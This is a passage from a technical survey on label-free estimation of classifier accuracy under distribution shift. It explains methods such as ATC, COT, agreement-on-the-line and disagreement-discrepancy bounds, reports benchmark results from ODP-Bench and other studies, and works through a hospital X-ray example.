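where ‖P‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. For four images and two classes,

- certain answers, two images in each class: score 1;
- certain answers, all four in one class: score 0.71;
- probability 0.5 for each class on every image: score 0.5.

Average confidence is 100% in both of the first two cases, but the nuclear norm distinguishes them.

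Using the nuclear norm to predict accuracy implicitly assumes that a good model spreads its predictions fairly evenly across classes. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A perfect, fully confident classifier would score 0.77, barely more than the 0.71 for one that confidently calls everyone healthy. A classifier that confidently called a random half of the patients ill would score 1. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one.

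*Neighbourhood invariance* measures how consistently a model labels altered copies of the same image. The evaluator makes several copies of each target image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and runs the model on them. The image's score is the largest share of copies that receive the same label. If the model labels nine of ten copies of an X-ray "pneumonia" and the tenth "healthy", that X-ray scores 0.9. The model's score is the average over the target images.

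This method assumes that the alterations preserve the true label and that the model's answers are less stable where it is wrong. The second assumption can fail when a model relies on a spurious feature. If a network recognises a hospital by the metal token in the corner of its X-rays, and every altered copy still shows the token, its answers may be stable and wrong. Suitable alterations can also be hard to find. Yu and colleagues did not run neighbourhood invariance on the two text datasets in ODP-Bench because they had no straightforward way to produce neighbouring texts.

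### Distance between source and target

Another approach is to measure how far the target inputs are from the source inputs and to expect lower accuracy at larger distances. Deng and Zheng proposed such a method in 2021, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*. It uses the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of inputs. The evaluator usually applies it to the features that a network computes from the images, not to their pixels. With means μ and covariance matrices Σ for the source (S) and target (T), the distance is

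‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 in the target, the distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The formula is the exact distance between two normal distributions, and Yu and colleagues note in their survey that it applies when the inputs follow such distributions.

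To convert the target's distance of 4.25 into a predicted accuracy, the evaluator needs several labelled datasets at different distances from the source, which they can make by rotating, blurring or otherwise transforming labelled source images. They measure the model's accuracy on each dataset and fit a line relating accuracy to distance. If accuracy is 88% at a distance of 1 and 80% at a distance of 3, it falls four points per unit of distance, so the predicted accuracy on the target is 75%.

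The regression assumes that, for a given distance, the real shift reduces accuracy by the same amount as the artificial ones. But a change of scanner and a blur may move images equally far from the source, even if only the blur removes detail the classifier needs. Garg and colleagues object that choosing suitable artificial shifts requires considerable knowledge of the real one. They tested a regression on DoC using photographs in which the target contained new subtypes of familiar classes, such as unseen breeds of dog. When the regression was fitted to shifts within the old subtypes, its predictions of accuracy on the new ones were off by an average of 13 points. The distance also depends only on inputs, so it cannot detect concept shift.

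*Projection norm* compares two trained networks instead of two sets of images. According to the survey, the evaluator carries out these steps:

1. Label the target images with the answers of the model under evaluation. These answers are called *pseudo-labels*.
2. Train a new network on the pseudo-labelled target images, from a chosen set of starting weights.
3. Train a reference network on the source data, from the same starting weights.
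4. Compute the distance between the two networks' final weights. A larger distance suggests lower accuracy.

A linear model that predicts a number shows what this distance measures. Suppose the model under evaluation and the reference both have weights (3, 4), but in the target only the first feature varies and the second is always zero. A new model that starts from zero weights can learn the 3 but not the 4, so it ends up with (3, 0), at a distance of 4 from the reference. The score reflects the part of what the model learned that the target inputs do not use. The survey reports a proof that, for linear models with more weights than training examples, projection norm captures more information about covariate shift than confidence does.

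It does not capture concept shift, because the pseudo-labels come from the model and would be the same even if the true labels changed. It also requires further training for each target.

### Confidence optimal transport

*Confidence optimal transport* (COT) estimates error as the Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions on the target and the label frequencies in the source. This distance is the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into another. To compute it, the evaluator assigns a label to every target image so that each label is as frequent as in the source. The distance for each image is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the assigned label, and the estimated error is the lowest average distance that any such assignment can achieve.

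Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and the classifier gives four target images pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The classifier alone would label the first three as pneumonia, with an average confidence of 75% across all four images. COT allows only two pneumonia labels, so the assignment that best matches the probabilities labels the first two images as pneumonia and the other two as healthy. The classifier's probabilities for these labels are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and COT's accuracy estimate is their average, 65%.

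If each image could keep the label the model prefers, COT's accuracy estimate would equal average confidence. COT restricts how labels are assigned, which can lower the estimate but never raise it. The restriction matters when a shift causes the model to predict some classes too often.

The thresholded form, COTT, uses costs the way ATC uses confidences. It sets a threshold so that the share of validation images with costs above it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target images with costs above the same threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 in this example, two of the four images would exceed it and the estimated accuracy would be 50%.

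Both forms assume the evaluator knows the target's label frequencies. ODP-Bench takes them from the validation labels, while Deng and colleagues describe COT with equal frequencies for all classes. If three of the four patients really had pneumonia, COT would count the classifier's correct third diagnosis as a likely error. COT is therefore a poor choice under label shift unless the evaluator can estimate the new frequencies.

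### Why would disagreement between two copies equal their error?

The remaining methods compare the answers of several models. If two copies of a network are trained on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples, they will disagree on some inputs. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that, on new data from the source, the rate of disagreement is often close to the copies' error rate. An evaluator can measure this disagreement without labels.

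Their explanation concerns the whole *ensemble* of copies that training could produce. For an input x, let q_k be the share of copies that answer with class k. Two independently trained copies both answer k with probability q_k², so

expected agreement = average over inputs of Σ q_k².

A randomly chosen copy is right when its answer is the true label Y, so

expected accuracy = average over inputs of Σ q_k · P(Y = k | x).

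Suppose the ensemble is calibrated for each class, meaning that among inputs where a share q of copies answers k, a share q have the label k. We can then group the inputs by q_k and replace P(Y = k | x) with q_k in the second average. This makes the two averages equal, so expected disagreement equals expected error.

For example, suppose that on every image 80% of copies choose one class and 20% the other. Two copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If the majority is right on 80% of images, the average copy is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. But if a shift makes the majority right on only 60% of images without changing the 80/20 split, the average copy's accuracy falls to 56% while agreement stays at 68%.

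The method therefore depends on the ensemble being calibrated on the target, which an evaluator cannot check without target labels. The survey mentions later work that questions whether ensembles stay calibrated as disagreement increases, which is when an evaluator would most need the estimate. The equality is also between averages over many training runs, so it may not hold for a single pair of copies.

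### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a way that does not require it to equal accuracy. They start from accuracy-on-the-line and look for a way to find the line's slope and intercept without target labels. Baek and colleagues plotted the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree on the source against the rate at which the same pairs agree on the target. They report three properties:

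- When the accuracies lie close to a line (an R² of at least 0.95), the agreements do too.
- In that case the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracies fit a line poorly (an R² of 0.75 or less), so do the agreements.

The table shows their results for five of the shifts, with all values after the probit transform. CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10.

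| Target | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tissue images | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

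The accuracy and agreement lines do not match exactly, even when both sets of points lie close to a line. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line for CIFAR-10.2 gives a target accuracy of about 84%, while the agreement line gives 88%. In a test on random subsets of ten models, CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six strongly linear shifts where the slopes differed significantly, though the test could have missed small differences on the other five.

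Baek and colleagues' simpler algorithm, ALine-S, fits a line to the probits of the agreements by least squares and then applies it to each model's source accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Suppose the new hospital has three neural networks with source accuracies of 95%, 92% and 85%. The three pairs agree on 94%, 90% and 86% of the source images, and on 85%, 81% and 77% of the hospital's images. The fitted line has a slope of 0.62 and an intercept of 0.07. It predicts target accuracies of 86%, 83% and 76% without any labels from the hospital.

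A second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement on the target. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept. For two models h and h′, this leaves

average target probit of h and h′ = target agreement probit + a · (average source probit of h and h′ − source agreement probit).

The average probit on each side of the equation is taken over the two models' accuracies. Each pair of models gives one equation, and the algorithm solves all the equations by least squares to estimate the unknown target accuracies. It needs at least three models, because two models give only one equation for two unknowns. In the hospital example, it estimates target accuracies of 86%, 83% and 77%.

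An evaluator with only one network can use versions saved at different points in training. Baek and colleagues found that these were enough to fit a useful line, though the estimates were slightly worse than with independently trained networks. The models must be neural networks, because with random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, agreements sometimes formed a line, but not the same line as the accuracies.

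Baek and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can check from unlabelled data whether the agreements form a line. If they don't, the evaluator has reason to distrust the estimate. But the check is reliable only if the observed link between agreement and accuracy holds. If only the definition of pneumonia changed, the networks would agree exactly as often as before and the line would fit just as well. A spurious feature that all the networks have learned could cause a similar failure, because they would agree on the same wrong answers. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal, and they leave explaining it to future research.

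### An upper bound from disagreement

An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to use may prefer a cautious upper bound on its error to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for another classifier, called a *critic*, that agrees with the model on the source and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. The *disagreement discrepancy* between the model h and a critic c is

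Δ(h, c) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source.

The true labels can take the place of the critic in this formula. The model's disagreement with them is its error, so the discrepancy between the model and the true labels is exactly target error minus source error. If this is no larger than the discrepancy of the best critic, then, apart from sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c).

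The evaluator can measure every term on the right-hand side from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Rosenfeld and Garg find a critic by keeping the network's features fixed and training a new linear classifier on them.

The earlier example with a single binary feature x shows how this differs from the older bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The model answers with x, its source error is 20%, and x = 1 in 60% of source cases and 78% of target cases. Of the four possible critics, the one that always answers 0 has the largest discrepancy. It disagrees with the model whenever x = 1, so its discrepancy is 78 − 60 = 18 points, and adding the source error gives a bound of 38%. This bound holds under both label shift and covariate shift, where the true errors were 14% and 22%. It is much tighter than the older bound, which was 72% or 80% because it included the joint error.

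The bound replaces the joint error with the condition that the true labels produce no larger a discrepancy than the best critic does. Apart from sampling error, this condition only restates the bound, so its value depends on whether there are independent reasons to believe it. The argument for it is that the search looks for the worst case, while real shifts are not designed to defeat a particular model. But a real shift can still be worse than any critic of the chosen type. If concept shift raised the error in the example to 50%, the true discrepancy would be 30 points, not 18, and the bound would be wrong.

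The choice of critics is therefore a compromise. A very flexible critic could agree with the model on every source image and disagree on almost every target image, which would push the bound towards 100%. A very simple critic may not reflect the harm that a real shift can do. The search may also fail to find the best critic of its type, which would make the bound too low.

### Which methods give an accuracy and which only a score?

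A hospital can directly compare its 85% accuracy requirement with an accuracy estimate or an error bound, but not with a ranking score. The table lists ranking scores separately, and some of them fall as accuracy rises.

| Method | Output | Needs besides the model and unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Accuracy | Nothing |
| DoC | Accuracy | Labelled validation data |
| ATC | Accuracy | Labelled validation data |
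| COT | Accuracy | Expected label frequencies |
| COTT | Accuracy | Labelled validation data |
| Disagreement of two copies | Accuracy | A second training run |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy | Labelled validation data and several neural networks |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Upper bound on error | Labelled validation data and a trained critic |
| Nuclear norm | Score | Nothing |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Score | Alterations that preserve the label |
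| Fréchet distance | Score | Source inputs |
| Projection norm | Score | Source data and two further training runs |

An evaluator can convert any of these scores into a predicted accuracy with a regression like the one for Fréchet distance. Deng and colleagues did this for the nuclear norm, fitting lines to a model's results on corrupted versions of ImageNet's validation photographs. The predicted accuracy depends on the labelled datasets used for the regression as well as on the score.

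Deng and colleagues distinguish between comparing one model's performance on many targets and comparing many models on one target. The evaluator also has to know which comparison a score suits, because a score can be good at the first and poor at the second. For example, Fréchet distance computed from one fixed set of features is the same for every model, so it cannot rank them. Confidence can rank models wrongly if some are more overconfident than others.

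Even DoC gives different rankings depending on whether an evaluator includes source accuracy. ODP-Bench describes it as the change in average confidence alone. Suppose classifier A has 92% source accuracy and loses nine points of confidence at the new hospital, while classifier B has 80% and loses two. Subtracting the lost confidence from source accuracy gives estimates of 83% for A and 78% for B, but the change in confidence alone would favour B.

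## How accurate are label-free predictions, and where do they fail?

Researchers test label-free methods on labelled target datasets, withholding the labels from the method. If the method predicts an accuracy, they can measure how many percentage points the prediction is off by. If it outputs only a score, they can check whether the scores rank models correctly.

### Errors in percentage points

Garg and colleagues kept a trained network fixed, estimated its accuracy on many targets and averaged the absolute errors. The table gives some of these averages in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. ATC here uses negative entropy. In the last four rows, each class combines several ImageNet classes, and the target contains either the subtypes used in training or new ones.

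| Target | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
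| Objects, same subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, but that error ranges from under one point to 18. On two further sets with new subtypes, it was off by 6.6 and 10.6 points. Suppose ATC estimates 90% accuracy at the new hospital. If its typical error is 0.8 points, the classifier almost certainly meets the 85% requirement, but if it is 11 points, the true accuracy could well be below 85%. An evaluator therefore has to know which row the new hospital resembles, but can't determine the size of the error from the unlabelled images.

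New subtypes are a hard case because ATC sets its threshold using familiar ones, and the source data do not determine how confident a network will be about a dog breed absent from its training. The regression on DoC did not solve the problem either. On new subtypes of living things, its predictions were off by 13 points, compared with 24 for DoC alone and 10 for ATC without any regression.

The 0.8 figure also depends on which version of ATC is used. The version that uses plain confidence was off by 2.2 points on the same natural shifts. On the corruptions, temperature scaling raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 points to 4.9 but lowered the confidence version's error from 3.3 to 2.5. So neither version is always better, and an evaluator without target labels has to choose between them in advance.

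### Do the methods rank models correctly?

ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, is a much larger test of ranking, with 29 target datasets, 10 methods and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by a method's score and by true accuracy, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

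ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. If a method orders five models correctly except that it swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7.

The table shows five of the methods on nine of the datasets. The last column counts the effective methods among all ten.

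| Target | ATC | DoC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement-on-the-line | COTT | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
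| Tissue images | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.83 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most methods do well on the corruptions of CIFAR-10, a kind of shift that earlier studies relied on heavily. They can also do well on some natural shifts. Nine of the ten methods were effective on NICO++, which has natural photographs with backgrounds such as grass, rock and water. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because changing the background causes mostly covariate shift and little concept shift.

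The results are worst on the three subpopulation datasets at the bottom. On CheXpert, four of the five methods shown tend to rank worse models above better ones, so a hospital would have done better choosing a model at random than following them.

### Why do the methods fail on blond men?

In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* explains that the dataset contains very few blond men, so models typically learn to use gender as a clue. Yu and colleagues tested label-free prediction methods on a target set made up entirely of blond men, the group on which models do worst. They suggest that the methods fail because ordinary models classify these men as not blond with high confidence.

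This could reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a hypothetical model A might rely heavily on gender and classify 20% of the blond men correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Model B might rely on gender less and classify 60% correctly, with an average confidence of 80%. Average confidence would rank A first, even though B is more accurate. Neighbourhood invariance and agreement-on-the-line could make the same mistake, because A's wrong answers may be stable and shared by similar networks.

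Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, a version of ATC that *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes, would probably not help. In a source like CelebA, "not blond" answers are nearly always right, so the threshold for that class would be low, and confident wrong answers about blond men would easily pass it.

COT and COTT have a different problem, label shift. Every man in this target is blond, but both methods assume that blond hair is as rare as in the source. If 20% of the source portraits show blond hair, COT must assign "not blond" to 80% of the target. It therefore estimates 20% accuracy for a perfect, fully confident model, which calls everyone blond. A model that confidently calls 80% of them "not blond" matches the source frequencies, so COT estimates its accuracy at 100%, when the true figure is 20%. This can explain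 COT's rank correlations of −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds, whose target contains only waterbirds on land. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to methods that assume stable label frequencies.

A further experiment tested whether spurious correlations caused the other failures. It again used PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with one category at a time as the target. Like the blond men, such a target contains only one label, but no strong spurious correlation sets it apart. The experiment used five methods that do not need a variety of labels: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, agreement-on-the-line and MaNo, which scores a model by a norm of its outputs.

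These five methods had an average rank correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 on each of the seven categories. On the subpopulation datasets, they averaged 0.29 for Waterbirds, 0.28 for CelebA and −0.50 for CheXpert. A target with a single label is therefore not enough to make these methods fail, which supports the explanation that spurious correlation causes the failures. The control is not conclusive, because PACS also differs from CelebA in other ways, such as its number of classes. The control also left out COT and COTT, the methods for which a single label matters most.

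The subpopulation results are less precise than reporting them to two decimal places suggests. Each dataset has 30 models, and the CelebA target has only 180 images. Even with 30 independent models, chance would often produce a ρ as far from zero as 0.3, and these models are not independent: they are six combinations of architecture and pretraining, each trained five times. ATC's ρ of 0.39 on CelebA is therefore weak evidence that it ranks models better than chance, but COT's −0.92 is too strong to dismiss as chance.

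### Pretraining, architecture and severity

How well a method works also depends on the models it ranks. On PACS, Yu and colleagues compared models pretrained on labelled images, on images without labels (MoCo) and on images with captions (CLIP). ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT ranked models most accurately after CLIP pretraining and least accurately after pretraining on labelled images. Yu and colleagues suggest that models pretrained without class labels are less overconfident. Agreement-on-the-line, however, worked best after pretraining on labelled images.

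Yu and colleagues also compared two architectures, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the larger vision transformer ViT-B/16. Of the four best methods, only ATC ranked the transformers better. They conclude that the performance of larger models is generally harder to predict. But the two networks differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause.

Training methods designed for shifted data made the models slightly easier to rank. On PACS, the average correlation over all ten prediction methods was 0.55 for plain training and between 0.57 and 0.62 for four alternatives. Some prediction methods changed much more, with COTT's correlation rising from 0.64 to 0.83 when the networks were trained with Mixup, which blends images. A prediction method's record on one kind of model may therefore not apply to another.

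Neighbourhood invariance ranked models less well as corruptions of ImageNet grew more severe. The ImageNet figures in the table above come from the most severe of five levels, so they may understate how well the methods do on mild corruption. Yet most methods did well on the strong shift in NICO++, so the size of a shift is not enough to judge whether a ranking can be trusted.

### How should an evaluator read a rank correlation?

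Many earlier studies reported correlations above 0.95, often close to 1. Yu and colleagues point out that these studies compared only models with the same architecture, while ODP-Bench mixes architectures, as a buyer's shortlist would. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested single networks on many artificially shifted datasets. For images, its score had rank correlations above 0.98 with accuracy. Stronger corruption lowers a network's accuracy and raises its average energy, a quantity computed from the network's raw outputs, so a score based on energy can rank the datasets by accuracy. Ranking different networks on one dataset is harder, because their outputs can be on different scales for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy.

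The same score, meta-distribution energy (MDE), correlates negatively with accuracy on 23 of the 29 datasets in ODP-Bench. It may still be informative, because Yu and colleagues seem to have ranked models as if a high MDE were good. Peng and colleagues link MDE to the model's loss, so a low MDE should indicate high accuracy. They convert MDE to an accuracy by regression, which works whether the correlation is positive or negative.

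If that is the reason, reversing the sign turns MDE's −0.83 on the CIFAR-10 corruptions into 0.83 and raises the average over the ten methods from 0.75 to 0.91. On CheXpert, where MDE's correlation is positive, the reversal lowers the average from −0.25 to −0.36. The published averages would then understate both how well the methods do on the corruptions and how badly they do on CheXpert.

A method can rank models perfectly and still estimate their accuracy badly. Suppose it predicts accuracies of 95%, 94% and 93% for three models whose true accuracies are 70%, 60% and 50%. Its rank correlation is 1, but its predictions are off by an average of 34 percentage points. Yu and colleagues made rank correlation their main measure because few of the methods estimate accuracy. A hospital therefore can't use their results to judge how far to trust an accuracy estimate of 90%.

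Agreement-on-the-line shows that worse calibration does not always mean a lower rank correlation. Disagreement equals error only when the ensemble is calibrated, and calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches, than on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The rank correlation was still higher on the cell images, at 0.98 against 0.93.

A high correlation over all models may also hide a poor ranking of the best ones, and the order of the best models matters more to a buyer than the order of the rest. On a version of NICO++ with water and outdoor scenes as the target, ATC's rank correlation was 0.95 over all the models but 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. The reverse occurred on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model had misclassified them. MaNo's overall correlation there was 0.42 in this comparison and only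 0.21 in the benchmark's main results, but nine of the eleven models it ranked highest were among the actual best eleven.

### Ranking cities and product categories

An evaluator may want to know where a single model will do worst, rather than how several models rank on one target. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, studied this question on two text tasks, detecting offensive tweets from 15 American cities and classifying Amazon reviews from 15 product categories as positive, neutral or negative.

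They trained or prompted a classifier on one domain and recorded its mistakes there. A second model, the error predictor, used those examples to judge which of the classifier's answers in other domains were wrong. They took the share of answers it judged correct as the estimated accuracy, ranked the domains by it, and compared that ranking with the true one.

Averaged over the 15 choices of training domain, the best rank correlation was 0.64 for the cities and 0.39 for the product categories. No error predictor was best at both. Gemma-3-12B, a language model, scored 0.64 on cities but −0.02 on product categories. A measure of semantic drift did better on product categories (0.30) than on cities (0.04).

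Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on products mainly to how close together the true accuracies were. The true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across product categories and 2.8 across cities. If most categories lie within 1.5 points of the average, an estimate off by two or three points can easily put them in the wrong order. When they added artificial errors to widen the gaps between domains, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

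The other condition they identify is that the predicted errors must match the real ones. An error predictor can be right about most individual answers without meeting this condition. For the cities, a simple linear error predictor had the highest accuracy on individual answers, 82.5%, but an average rank correlation of only 0.13. Gemma's accuracy was 68.7%.

The base rate may explain this. If a classifier is right on 81% of tweets, an error predictor that always predicts "correct" is also right 81% of the time, but it estimates 100% accuracy for every city. To rank cities, a predictor has to detect more errors in the cities where the classifier makes more.

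### When stable class frequencies help

COT failed on blond men because the class frequencies had changed. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested a setting where they could assume that these frequencies stayed constant. A marine radar has to separate the echoes of ships and buoys from clutter, the echoes of the sea surface. The clutter changes with the weather, which can make a detector report too many or too few targets even when the true proportion of targets is constant.

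Their data came from 71 recordings made hourly off the Chinese coast, in conditions from calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each detector on the other 70. Their two methods, POT and TPOT, match the detector's outputs to the class frequencies in the source and are essentially the same as COT and COTT.

The table gives average errors in percentage points. Zang and colleagues grouped the recordings by the detector's true error rate and weighted each group equally, so that the many easy recordings would not dominate the average.

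| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| DoC | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| ATC (plain confidence) | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

ATC, the most accurate method in Garg and colleagues' comparison, was off by 27 points here. Because of the weighting, this figure does not represent its error on a typical recording. The confidence-based methods were fairly accurate when the detector worked well but underestimated the detector's error when it worked badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

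POT and TPOT did so well because their assumption suited the data. COTT, which uses the same approach, had correlations of −0.83 or lower on the subpopulation datasets, where the assumption was false. Zang and colleagues also note that errors can leave the class frequencies unchanged. If a detector misses 50 ships and reports 50 patches of clutter as ships, its total is still right despite the 100 mistakes.

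### Warning signs before trusting an estimate

An evaluator who knows the target's true class frequencies from another source can compare them with the model's predicted frequencies. Zang and colleagues prove that the model's error is at least as large as the gap between the two. Suppose hospital records show that 10% of the patients X-rayed have pneumonia, and the classifier reports it in 30%. At least 20% of its answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 80%. That is below the hospital's requirement, and any label-free estimate above 80% is too high.

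A second check uses the labelled source data to look for confident mistakes in small groups. In the scanner example, the classifier is right on 65% of the portable images in the source. Suppose that 90% of those images lie above ATC's threshold. ATC then overestimates accuracy on portable images by 25 points. In the source, portable images are only 10% of the total, and an underestimate on fixed images cancels out the error. At the new hospital, portable images are 40% of the total. If confidence within each group stays the same, ATC estimates 91% accuracy there, but the true accuracy is 83%. The evaluator could discover this problem before collecting any images from the new hospital, if someone has recorded the scanner type.

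New subtypes of a class are another reason for caution, because Garg and colleagues found errors of 7 to 18 points in such cases. Staff at the new hospital may know that it treats a form of pneumonia or uses a make of scanner that is missing from the source data. For agreement-on-the-line, a poor linear fit between the agreement rates is also a reason for caution. Baek and colleagues had found a poor fit on the tissue images, where the method's rank correlation in ODP-Bench was −0.64.

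When methods give very different estimates for the same target, at least one must be badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, especially when the methods all use confidence. In the radar study, average confidence, DoC and ATC all missed the worst failures, with errors in the same direction.

An evaluator choosing between models should compare the gaps between their estimated accuracies with the method's past errors on similar shifts. If two classifiers have estimated accuracies of 86% and 84%, and the method is typically off by five points for reasons that differ between models, ranking them by these estimates is little better than guessing.

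## How much shift can a model withstand, judged from source data alone?

Label-free prediction still needs inputs from the target. A company that sells one X-ray classifier to many hospitals may have only labelled source data. It can still work out how different a hospital would have to be before the classifier became unacceptable, though it can't estimate the accuracy at a particular hospital. For instance, in the earlier scanner example, accuracy stays above 85% until a third of the images come from portable scanners.

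Two general measures extend this idea to shifts in many variables. *Worst-case subpopulation performance* is the worst average result under a shift of a given size. *Stability* is the size of the smallest shift that produces a result chosen in advance as unacceptable. They quantify two of the intrinsic properties that Yu and colleagues list, distributional robustness and stability.

### The worst result for a given amount of shift

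Both measures use a *loss*, a number that is higher for worse answers. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is the error rate. The evaluator chooses variables Z that describe each case, such as the type of scanner or the patient's age. μ(Z) is the average loss among source cases with the same Z.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, which expands a 2021 conference paper, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. Formally, they allow a distribution Q of Z if the source distribution P is a mixture aQ + (1 − a)Q′ with a ≥ α. The allowed distributions form an *uncertainty set*, the set of possible targets over which the evaluator looks for the worst case. An equivalent rule is that no kind of case may become more than 1/α times as common as in the source. The measure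 is the highest average loss in this set:

W_α = max over allowed Q of E_Q[μ(Z)].

To find it, the evaluator ranks source cases by μ(Z) and averages over the worst fraction α. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk.

In the scanner example, let Z be the type of scanner. Portable images make up 10% of the source, so the worst 10% subpopulation consists entirely of them and has 65% accuracy. The worst 20% is half portable and half fixed, with 80% accuracy. In the worst 25%, 40% of the images are portable and accuracy is 83%. The new hospital has the same mix, although the calculation used no data from it.

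Li and colleagues suggest basing α on the size of a group that matters. They wanted good predictions of the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest racial group in that age range made up 5% of the data, so they proposed α = 5%. An evaluator with no such group in mind can set an acceptable loss and find the smallest α for which W_α still meets it. This α is called the *certificate of robustness*. For the hospital's 85% requirement it is 30%, because a subpopulation of that size can be at most one third portable. A smaller certificate is better, since it means the model does acceptably on smaller groups.

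### The smallest shift that produces an unacceptable result

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure the size of a shift by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If cases of kind z have frequency p(z) in the source and q(z) in the target, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A model's stability at a threshold y is the smallest divergence of any target on which the model's average loss is at least y.

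To raise the classifier's error from 8% to 20% by changing only the scanner mix, half of the images must be portable. The divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 nats.

The hospital tolerates at most 15% error. Error reaches that level when one third of the images are portable, a shift of 0.20 nats from the source. The new hospital, with 40% portable images, is 0.31 nats from the source, so the shift is too large for the classifier to stay within the limit.

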